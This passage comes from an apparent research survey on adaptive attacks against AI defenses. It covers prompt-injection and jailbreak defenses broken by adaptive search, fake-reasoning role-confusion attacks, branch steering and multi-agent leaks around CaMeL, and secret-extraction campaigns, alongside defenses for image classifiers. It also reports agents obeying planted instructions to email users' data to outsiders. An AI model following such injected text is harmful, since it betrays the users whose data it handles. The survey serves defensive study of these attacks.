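The argument assumes that the operator can't change the defense once the attack begins, that the attacker can learn how it works or at least observe its results, and that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. These assumptions fit some cases much better than others. An artist can't recall copies of a picture that is already online, but a company that hosts a chatbot can update it overnight.

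### A test of twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defenses for language models. They released the study in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. Three of the defenses add text to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, and four use a separate filter to detect attacks. The other two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a secret word the model has to repeat.

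The attacks come from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search, and human red-teaming. All four follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the most promising, and uses the results to propose better ones.

Gradient methods replace individual tokens, as greedy coordinate search does. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the candidates, and the researchers train it on the scores. They gave this model the methods section of the paper that introduced each defense, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for every test case. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, using at most 800 queries per case. For the human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch how the agent responded to their text and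 then revise the text.

The researchers tested no defense against all four attack families. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, using reinforcement learning for four defenses and search for the other eight. They tried gradient search on only one, because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. This suits their purpose, since they count a defense as broken if any adaptive attack beats it.

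The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them. Even the most resistant defense in the main comparison failed 71 percent of the time. The contest also shows why an attacker needs only one success, since only a few percent of submissions worked on many challenges, but the contestants together beat every challenge.

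The model behind the defense made a large difference. When GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ran the agent, the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases with no defense and in 47 to 81 percent with a defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures. They left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the scenarios. The twelve defenses they tested therefore do not represent everything an operator could use.

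Some of the study's twelve defenses reuse attack techniques and some don't, and both kinds failed. This is strong evidence that tests with fixed attacks are misleading, but it does not show that borrowing from attacks makes a defense more fragile. Earlier work on images addresses this question more directly, because several groups turned particular attack techniques into defenses and other researchers then tried to break them.

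### Honeypots in image classifiers

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". An attacker can often change its answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and attackers usually find one by following the classifier's gradients toward the answer they want.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tried to catch such attackers by planting weaknesses for them to find. They borrowed the method from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern triggers a chosen answer. For each category $y_t$ they made a faint pattern $\Delta$ of small random squares, added it to some training images, and labeled those images $y_t$. They then trained the classifier $F$ to minimise

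$$\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\,\ell(y_t, F(x+\Delta)).$$

The first term trains the classifier to answer correctly on ordinary images, and the second trains it to associate the pattern with its category. An attacker trying to get the answer $y_t$ will tend to find the planted shortcut, because it is easier to reach than the classifier's natural weaknesses. The defenders record the average activations that the pattern produces and reject any image whose activations point in nearly the same direction.

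Shan and colleagues tried six standard attacks on four image datasets. With honeypots for every category, the detector caught at least 94 percent of attacks while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point at most. They also tried their own adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker removed the honeypots from a copy of the classifier and used it to find adversarial examples, but these rarely fooled the original.

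Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense after a conference had accepted the paper. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that he broke the basic version two and a half hours after first looking at the code. The attack had to fool both the classifier and the detector. Until the classifier gave a wrong answer, the search looked for changes to the image that would cause one without making the image easier to detect. It then looked for changes that would fool the detector.

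Carlini measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. Guessing gives 0.5. The defense had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, but Carlini's attack lowered its score to 0.02.

Carlini could locate the honeypots without knowing which activations the defenders had recorded. Ordinary attacks ran into the honeypots so reliably that he could generate some, average their activations, and get a good estimate of what to avoid. The honeypots were therefore easier to locate when they worked better against ordinary attacks.

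Shan and colleagues described these attacks in their own paper and proposed a partial repair, in which the detector compares only a random 5 percent of the neurons and the operator can change the selection at any time. On images of handwritten digits, this cut the success rate from nearly 90 percent to about 40 percent for an attacker who knew the recorded activations.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) soon broke the repaired defense. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they extended Carlini's method and attacked honeypots with random neuron selection on small color photographs. With the detector set to reject 5 percent of ordinary images, their attack succeeded every time, whereas the original evaluation had reported a 2 percent success rate for changes of the same size. When they made the detector strict enough to reject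 half of all ordinary images, the attack still succeeded 93 percent of the time.

This is mainly overfitting, because the detector recognised the route that existing search methods took through the classifier and missed attacks that avoided it. There is also some shared weakness, because the classifier was no harder to fool than before. With the detector off, nearly all the standard attacks worked more than 90 percent of the time, so the protection depended entirely on detection.

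### Counterattacking each image

Other researchers defended classifiers by running an optimisation on every incoming image to try to undo any changes an attacker had made. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine such defenses. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images classified correctly, with and without each defense to see whether it added anything.

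Two of the nine look very much like attacks. Wu and colleagues (2021) even called their paper *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense*. They reasoned that a wrong answer is less stable than a right one, so a general push against all the answers should dislodge the wrong one first. Their defense looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image that raises the classifier's loss summed over all $K$ categories:

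$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x+\delta), k).$$

The search uses the same gradient steps as an attacker's, with the same limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each color value.

Wu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 65.7 percent. Croce and colleagues measured 61.0 percent using attacks that accounted for the defense and its randomness, while the same classifier without the defense scored 63.0 percent. The defense made almost no difference on two other classifiers. One scored 59.2 percent with or without it, and the other scored 45.2 against 45.0 percent. The defense also made each classification take about 46 times as long.

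Alfarra and colleagues (2022) pushed in the opposite direction. Their defense adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer $\hat y$, by minimising $L(f(x'), \hat y)$. If an attacker has already changed that answer from "cat" to "dog", the defense makes the classifier more confident in "dog". Croce and colleagues point out that the defense therefore "inherits the decision boundary" of the original classifier, meaning the line between one answer and another.

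The defense nevertheless did well in its first tests because it leaves the classifier highly confident almost everywhere. Many attacks follow small changes in confidence, and these attacks could no longer detect them. Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2 percent robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the classifier's final answer, and found 66.6 percent both with and without the defense.

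Alfarra's method shows this shared weakness especially clearly, because it relies on the classifier's prediction to repair an image that the classifier has already misclassified. Wu's method also depends on the classifier's gradients, although it is at least designed to change the current prediction.

The original evaluations of all nine defenses overstated their robustness, and four left the classifier weaker than before. The largest gain was from 0 to 33.7 percent, for a defense that cleans images with a separate generative model and takes 176 times as long to run. That is a real improvement, but the result is still well below what the better ordinary classifiers achieved.

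Some of the errors came from the testing software. Two teams computed attacks on the undefended classifier and then tried them on the defended one. When the software failed to find an attack, it returned the original picture, so most of the supposed attacks were unaltered pictures. In one case, the defense appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.9 to 60.9 percent. When Croce and colleagues also tried the altered pictures from unsuccessful attacks, the figure fell to 52.2 percent.

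### Protecting artists' pictures

Artists have also used adversarial examples as a defense outside the laboratory. Text-to-image models can learn to imitate an artist's style from a few pictures, and many artists worry about losing customers to imitations. Before posting their work online, they can use Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth to make small changes to it that interfere with this learning. People have downloaded such tools more than a million times. Shan and several colleagues from the honeypot work also built Glaze.

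*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) argues that having to act first is especially bad for artists. Once a forger has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't change its protection, but the forger can try one method after another and wait for better ones to appear.

To test the tools, Hönig and colleagues trained an open image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they generated images from ten prompts and paired them with images from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five online workers judged each pair for quality and for closeness to the artist's style. Workers would prefer the image from the model trained on protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never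 if it worked perfectly.

Glaze did poorly even when the forger made no attempt to get around it. People preferred the forger's image 30 percent of the time, although Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to small differences in the training setup, such as the software library and settings. The protection was overfitted to the training script its builders had used, and an artist can't control which script a forger runs.

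The forger did better still after cleaning the pictures. The most effective method used a standard image upscaler and brought the median preference to 40 percent or more for each tool. It worked about equally well for contemporary and historical artists, at 43.5 and 42.2 percent. The forger can use a service that trains a model on pictures the customer supplies, without access to the model's weights.

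The cleaning step is the closest of these cases to override, since the forger can rewrite every pixel the artist changed. Unlike in a strict override, the forger doesn't need the artist's technique. Hönig and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method that used the model's internals, but it had no significant advantage over the simple one.

These results don't show that the tools have no effect. A preference of 40 percent is still below 50, and some artists kept much more protection than others. Hönig and colleagues also report that a forger who picks the best of four methods for each image beats the model trained on unprotected art, but that comparison gives the forger four tries and the other model one. The judges were also not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

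Updated versions of Glaze and Mist did not stop the same methods. The makers of Glaze then released version 2.1 specifically to counter those methods. It can help with new pictures, but pictures that artists protected with earlier versions remain exposed.

### How demanding should the test be?

Supporters of attack-derived defenses can reply that resisting an attacker with almost unlimited computing power is a very demanding standard. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defense is to break, which is what many operators care about most. If each attempt costs an attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. A defense that lowers $p$ from 50 to 5 percent will still fail against a patient attacker, but it makes each success ten times as expensive. That could deter a spammer who earns little from each success, though probably not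 someone trying to steal a large sum.

The study's own data provide a rough check on this reply. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed without a defense, and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defense. For GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 without a defense and between 38 and 110 with one. These medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the protection somewhat. Even so, the defenses often added a few dozen queries or fewer, and an attacker would not need anything like unlimited computing power to run them.

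A company could make even 46 queries hard to complete by suspending an account after several suspicious failures. Suspensions would help less against prompt injection, because an attacker can rehearse on a separate account before sending the final email.

Carlini suggests that a defense can be valuable even if someone eventually breaks it, provided that breaking it takes a new idea. The basic honeypots did not meet this standard, since careful use of ordinary gradient descent was enough to break them.

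A weak defense can also do harm if people trust it too much. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists may post work they would otherwise keep offline, and the tools also slightly degrade the pictures. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, as long as operators treat them as one limited part of a larger system.

It is also unclear how far the record on images applies to language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argues that defending text is harder. Image researchers usually agreed on a small limit for how much an attacker could change, whereas someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. But the paper also notes that automated attacks work less well on text, because tokens are discrete and nobody can write an exact formula for harm. Evaluators face the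 same difficulty as attackers, so a defense's success in testing is less reassuring.

Rando and colleagues consider the argument that stopping a jailbreak may be simpler than classifying images correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models seem harder to break with typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. They also agree that companies protect users by combining several safeguards and keeping some details secret, but worry that this prevents outsiders from testing the systems properly.

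Attack-derived defenses have also had one important success on images. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that training a classifier on attacks optimised during training has produced meaningful robustness, at least to the kinds of attack used. A good enough defense can therefore partly overcome the disadvantage of moving before the attacker.

An operator may also be able to limit what the attacker can do. In the invented example, defense A was the worst choice only because of attack Y. If the operator could make Y impossible, the attacker's best result against A would fall from 95 to 30 percent. That would make A the best choice, ahead of C at 40 percent and B at 60 percent.

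## The view that control of the channel decides

An operator can rule out an attack by denying the attacker access to the place where the attack must be inserted. On this view, whether the attacker can write where a defense acts matters much more than whether the defense began as an attack.

If an operator adds the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues to a model, someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove it, but a customer who can only type messages can't. The vector has the same origin in both cases, and only the access differs.

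### Who can write where

Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker and the operator each control. For Zhou and colleagues, the attacker is the user, who can rewrite the message freely but cannot change the system prompt, the special tokens that mark the speakers' turns, or the defensive suffix. Russinovich trusts the user and assumes the attacker is an outsider who controls only what the agent's tools return, such as web pages and emails. This outsider cannot change the user's message, the activations or the software that runs the model.

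*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the user as trusted, and puts the boundary "between the agent and the data it reads". The attacker can write at least one thing the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but doesn't know the user's request or which defense is running. The only feedback the attacker gets is whether an attack has succeeded.

The user's message is therefore the attacker's channel for Zhou and colleagues, but a trusted one for Russinovich and for Ma and colleagues. A channel's safety depends on the deployment and the attacker. The table shows the attacker's usual access in four deployments. "Write" means the attacker can set the channel's contents directly, and "influence" means the attacker can affect them only by writing somewhere else.

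| Deployment (attacker) | Prompt text | Answer opening | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat (the user) | Write, in own messages | Influence | Influence | Neither |
| Agent reading untrusted documents (a document's author) | Write, in own document | Influence | Influence | Neither |
| Interface that accepts prefilled answers (the customer) | Write, often including the system prompt | Write | Influence | Neither |
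| Downloadable weights (whoever runs the copy) | Write | Write | Write | Write |

Some of these entries need explaining. A chat user can't write the opening of the answer, but can influence it with an adversarial suffix.

The "neither" entries for weights have exceptions. A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change the weights of a private copy, and people who publish text online may slightly influence future models trained on it.

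The last row covers only attacks on the attacker's own copy. Someone who sends a malicious email to a company's email agent is in the second row, even if the agent is built on an open model. The sender can download the same model and use its gradients to design the email, so open weights greatly increase what the attacker knows. But they don't change what the attacker can write and, as Russinovich points out, they give no access to the agent's tools or credentials.

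The table helps to predict override, but not overfitting.

### Writing and influencing

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so every prompt changes them. An operator can reserve the activations for a defense but can't isolate them from what the attacker types. The protection this gives depends on how much an attacker can do through the prompt alone.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare text and activation edits in a simple case. An attention head, the part of a model that passes information between tokens, takes a weighted average over the tokens it can see. If token $j$ carries information $v_j$ and receives weight $a_j$, the head's output is

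$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose someone adds a token $p$ to the end of a prompt whose last token was $t$. Editing $t$ has the same effect on this output if the edited token has

$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

For example, if $t$ has weight 1 and $p$ has weight 3, the edited token needs weight 4 and information that is one quarter $t$ and three quarters $p$. Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists, provided the attention a token gets can be changed without changing the information it carries.

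The proof covers a single layer and holds the other activations fixed. It shows that an edit can reproduce the effect of an added word, but there may be no word that reproduces or cancels a given edit. An operator who edits activations therefore has options that an attacker who can only type text may lack.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study the opposite direction in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, and prove that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces the activations that steering produces. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so they reach only scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost certainly moves the activations off those points. The distance between a steered activation and a prompted one is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. Finding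 one set of weights where the distance is above zero therefore proves that it is zero almost nowhere. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none.

This protects an operator less than it may seem to. An attacker doesn't need an exact match, since different activations can lead to the same words. The argument would also apply to a steering vector too small to change any answer. Mishra and colleagues go beyond their proof when they conclude that no prompt produces the steered behavior. They are still right to advise against treating an attack that edits activations as evidence that a hosted user could do the same by typing.

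Measurements can show how far an attacker's influence reaches. CounterSteer, Russinovich's defense, subtracts a vector of fixed size from each activation and then restores the activation's original length. This changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one, so an attacker might weaken the defense with text that produces longer activations. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the best such text made activations only about 1 percent longer. The smallest increase that Russinovich tried, 25 percent, made some attacks work again. The attacker could influence the activations, but too weakly for this method to succeed.

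An attacker's words can also spread to places that a defense doesn't cover. In some attacks that got past CounterSteer, the model quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and then acted on the quotation. CounterSteer edits only tool results, so it left the quoted copy unchanged.

### Position and secrecy

A defense may be hard to attack because the attacker can't reach it or because the attacker doesn't know about it. Security researchers have long distrusted the second kind of protection. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. Nasr and colleagues cite him in assuming that their attackers know how each defense works.

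One way to apply the principle is to imagine that the operator publishes everything. A customer using the hosted model who learns the exact steering vector still can't subtract it. A customer who learns the exact wording of a defensive suffix can't delete it either, but can optimise a message to work despite it. Each defense's position protects it from removal, but an attacker may still find a way around it.

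Russinovich tested this by giving the attacker CounterSteer's exact vector and strength and letting the attacker compute gradients through the defended model. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, so the defense's strength against this kind of attack depended little on secrecy.

The defense in *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) is more exposed. It inserts punctuation marks into the user's message at positions chosen by an evolutionary search. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, one who knows it exists, and one who knows the exact rule. They tested only the first and claim no robustness against the third. The user can't switch the rule off, but someone who knew it could apply it themselves and look for messages that still worked afterwards.

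Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, as long as the operator can easily replace it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a defense, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which keeps changing the separators around untrusted text so that attackers can't predict them. An operator can safely publish the method and keep only the current separator secret. But this secrecy doesn't guarantee protection, because a model may follow a planted instruction even if the attacker never guesses the separator.

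### Boundaries inside the prompt

Chat software puts tags around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, assumes that an attacker's text can't escape its own tags, although it may contain imitations of other tags. Software can keep the text inside its tags, but it can't ensure that the model uses those tags to judge where the text came from.

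In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer where text comes from mainly by how it sounds. They trained a classifier to identify, from a model's activations, which role the model assigns to each token. The training data placed identical web text inside each of five kinds of tags, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

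They then gave the classifier a short conversation about gardening that included some of the model's reasoning. On average, the classifier gave an 85 percent probability that this text was reasoning when the tags were correct, 83 percent when there were no tags, and 85 percent when the tags attributed the whole conversation to the user.

An attacker can exploit this. Ye and colleagues had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style and added it to harmful requests in the user's message. Across six OpenAI models, this attack's success rates ranged from 17 percent to over 80 percent, compared with at most 4 percent for standard jailbreaks. When they reworded the fake reasoning to remove the target's style but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models treated text in the user's message much as if they had produced it themselves.

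This explanation may not hold for every model. Russinovich repeated the measurement on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Planted text that registered more strongly as the user's was more likely to succeed on gpt-oss-20b, but there was no such link on Qwen3-30B.

Putting the user's request last in the prompt is not a technical barrier either. Against the sandwich defense, which repeats the request at the end of the prompt, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request. Repeating the request did not help, because the model could treat the attacker's task as part of fulfilling it.

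Position can still matter. Under adaptive attack, the defensive patches of Xiong and colleagues worked much better after the user's message than before it. But the model only tends to give later text priority, and nothing forces it to. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) reports that rules in the prompt stopped four direct attacks on every model tested but worked inconsistently against an indirect one. It recommends treating such rules as a guardrail rather than the final security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that delimiters and system prompts "do not create cryptographic separation".

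### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Advocates of security by design accept these objections and draw the stronger conclusion that if the model may obey anything it reads, the operator should limit what can happen when it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

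The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where a guarantee rests on a small "trusted computing base". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a component that the attacker cannot influence, which is stricter than requiring that the attacker can't write to it. A language model that reads untrusted text doesn't meet this definition, because the text can influence what the model does.

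They compare the model with a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data, so the processor never runs its contents as a program. If that feature worked only 99 percent of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before reading anything untrusted, the assistant commits to two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. Even if an instruction planted in a calendar entry completely fools the model, it can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

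Other designs restrict the attacker further. To find invoices among a user's files, an agent can send each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice. A more general design uses two models. A planner has the tools but never receives untrusted text, while a reader processes that text and has no tools. The planner can pass the reader's results from one tool to another without processing them itself.

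CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this separation further. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* how it works:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the reading model when it needs to extract something from untrusted text.
3. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
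4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose the program has to find Bob's email address in a chat and send him a message. An attacker who can post in the chat might trick the reading model into returning the wrong address. The program would stay the same, but a policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the call.

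The protection comes from ordinary software that the attacker can't rewrite, not from making the model harder to fool. It therefore doesn't matter much whether the model has the weaknesses that attacks exploit.

### What still gets through

CaMeL's planner fixes the possible steps, but untrusted data can still affect which of them the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear there. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in a standard test of agents that use simpler tools.

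An attacker can exploit those branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click it and open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". The restrictions also made the agents less useful, and the larger commercial models kept at most 57 percent of their normal performance.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the database agent and the coordinator both safely handled as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request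 as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The attacker could in effect write to a channel that the messaging agent reserved for its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having the agents pass data separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with the fix. Attacks rarely got through the gap in their tests, but it matters because the design is supposed to offer a guarantee.

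Someone also has to decide what each task permits. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions have to change after the agent has read untrusted text.

Some tasks depend on outside instructions. An agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and a user may ask it to do what an email says. Russinovich leaves requests of the second kind out of scope, and Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on them. A strict design would have to refuse many such tasks or ask the user to approve each step, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions.

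Security by design also offers little protection against most jailbreaks, because the harm usually lies in the answer itself and there may be no later action to block. An operator can check the answer before showing it to the user, but the check usually relies on another model's judgment, which an attacker may also be able to influence.

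## Defensive text in a prompt the attacker also writes in

Adding text to the prompt is one of the easiest ways to defend a model, but it puts the defense in the same input as the attack. The model processes the operator's text and the attacker's text as one sequence, and only its training determines which it follows.

### Robust Prompt Optimization under stronger attacks

When Zhou and colleagues let attackers optimise against their defensive suffix, the suffix kept nearly all of its effect. Nasr and colleagues later tested it on HarmBench, where their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 percent of the time and their gradient attack 96 percent.

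At those rates the suffix can hardly have helped. Even if the reinforcement-learning attack always worked on the undefended model, the suffix would have lowered its success rate by only two percentage points. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the suffix. One successful prompt presented a harmful request as background for a spy thriller. It did not target the suffix, and Zhou and colleagues had even included a role-play jailbreak in their training.

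The attackers therefore did not need to override the suffix. The failure looks more like overfitting, since the suffix resisted the attacks Zhou and colleagues ran but not stronger ones.

The adaptive test of the suffix used GCG and PAIR, the same two automated attacks used to train it. Nasr and colleagues note that gradient attacks on text need extensive tuning, so a failed standard run is weak evidence that no working attack exists. Their own gradient attack, from the same family as GCG, succeeded almost every time.

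The reinforcement-learning attacker also had a description of the defense and could shift toward whatever kind of prompt was working.

Some of the gap may come from the benchmark, since even fixed attacks succeeded more often against the suffix on HarmBench than on JailbreakBench. But Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attacks had already beaten the suffix about half the time on Llama 2, where Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of zero.

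### Repeating the user's instruction

The sandwich defense did just as badly. It failed about 1 percent of the time under fixed attacks but more than 95 percent under adaptive search. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters, failed about as often under both kinds of automated attack. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people broke the sandwich defense 178 times and Spotlighting 265 times, but these are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which defense is better. Spotlighting does not borrow from attacks, so its failure suggests that the problem is relying on prompt text, whether or not the text comes from an attack technique.

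The 1 percent figure also depends on the model and the benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested the sandwich on small open models with fixed injections planted in data. The combined attack succeeded 21 percent of the time on Llama 3, down from 86 percent with no defense, and 35 percent on Qwen2, down from 100 percent. A simpler injection that relies on line breaks still worked half the time on Llama 3.

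Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker adapts to the shield prompts that Chen and colleagues built by adding injection-style text to the sandwich, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown. The sandwich results are a reason to doubt the shield prompts, but they can't be used to estimate that rate. The added text might help, for example by making a task that the attacker has presented as a prerequisite look finished. But an attacker who knows about the shield might write an injection that allows for it. Researchers could run the same adaptive search against the plain sandwich and the shield prompts on the same agent.

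*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) already showed the danger of testing defenses only with fixed injections. Its optimised injections lost 32 percent of their effect when the operator added a defense. The researchers then optimised again, averaging the attacker's objective over variations of the prompt. The new injections, trained on only five examples, worked better against the defenses than the old ones had worked without any defense.

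*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses in this way. Four change the input by warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around the data, repeating the user's instruction, or paraphrasing the data. Three try to detect attacks, and the last fine-tunes the model on attacks it had resisted. The test used 100 cases in which an agent reads a planted instruction to harm its user or steal the user's data.

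The attacker had white-box access and could add a string, usually 20 tokens long, beside the planted instruction. The string was optimised to make the agent begin its next step by choosing the attacker's tool. Optimising each string took about half an hour on one GPU. The attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense.

Without a defense or an optimised string, the planted instructions worked 56 percent of the time on an agent built on Vicuna and 9 percent of the time on one built on Llama 3. The Llama agent was therefore easier to attack when it had a defense and the attacker used an optimised string than when there was neither. To see how much of this came from adapting the string to the defense, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings optimised against undefended agents.

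| Defense | Agent | String made for the undefended agent | String adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which includes most GCG strings. To get past it, the attackers switched to a method that produces more natural wording. Against the paraphrasing defense, they trained an extra string that led the paraphraser to reproduce the part they needed.

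Before the attackers adapted, the sandwich defense outperformed the other prompt changes, partly because it made the Vicuna agent produce more unusable output, which didn't count as a successful attack. Strings optimised against the sandwich worked much better on it than strings optimised against other defenses. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same types of attack worked with and without the defense. An optimised string may depend on the exact tokens around it, while a plausible story can work in many prompts.

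Zhan and colleagues had less success on AgentDojo, a benchmark with much longer prompts. Their adaptive attacks succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with no defense, 7 with a warning in the prompt, and 5 with a language model as detector. Sixteen cases are too few to rank the defenses. Long prompts seem to make the gradient search harder, but they did not stop the search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on the same benchmark.

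Newer models still have this problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker model that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a defended model. It tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

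Output filtering was the only defense that worked, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code checked each response before the user could see it, so the attacker's text couldn't change the filter's rules. This approach suits protecting secrets because the operator knows in advance what must not appear. Harmful advice can take any form, so a simple check in code is much less likely to catch it.

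### Using susceptibility as a sensor

Known-answer detection finds injections by exploiting a model's tendency to follow them. Before an application processes a document, the operator gives it to a separate detector model with an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. The detector should return the key if the document is clean. If the document contains a planted instruction, the detector may follow that instead and leave out the key, in which case the operator rejects the document.

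The defense therefore relies on the same weakness that the attacker exploits. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* found that this defense was the most effective of the existing detectors it compared, but that it missed injections that failed to override the detector's instruction. Such an injection can still work on the application, because the application puts the document in a different prompt.

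Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by making the detector even more susceptible to planted instructions. They fine-tuned it to return the key for clean documents and omit it when a document contained a planted instruction. During training, they also simulated an attacker who adapts to the detector.

Let $g$ be the detector, $f$ the application's model, $k$ the key and $d$ the instruction to repeat it. The user's instruction is $s$, a clean document is $x$, a contaminated one is $x_c$, and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model gives the stated output. For one pair of documents, the training objective is

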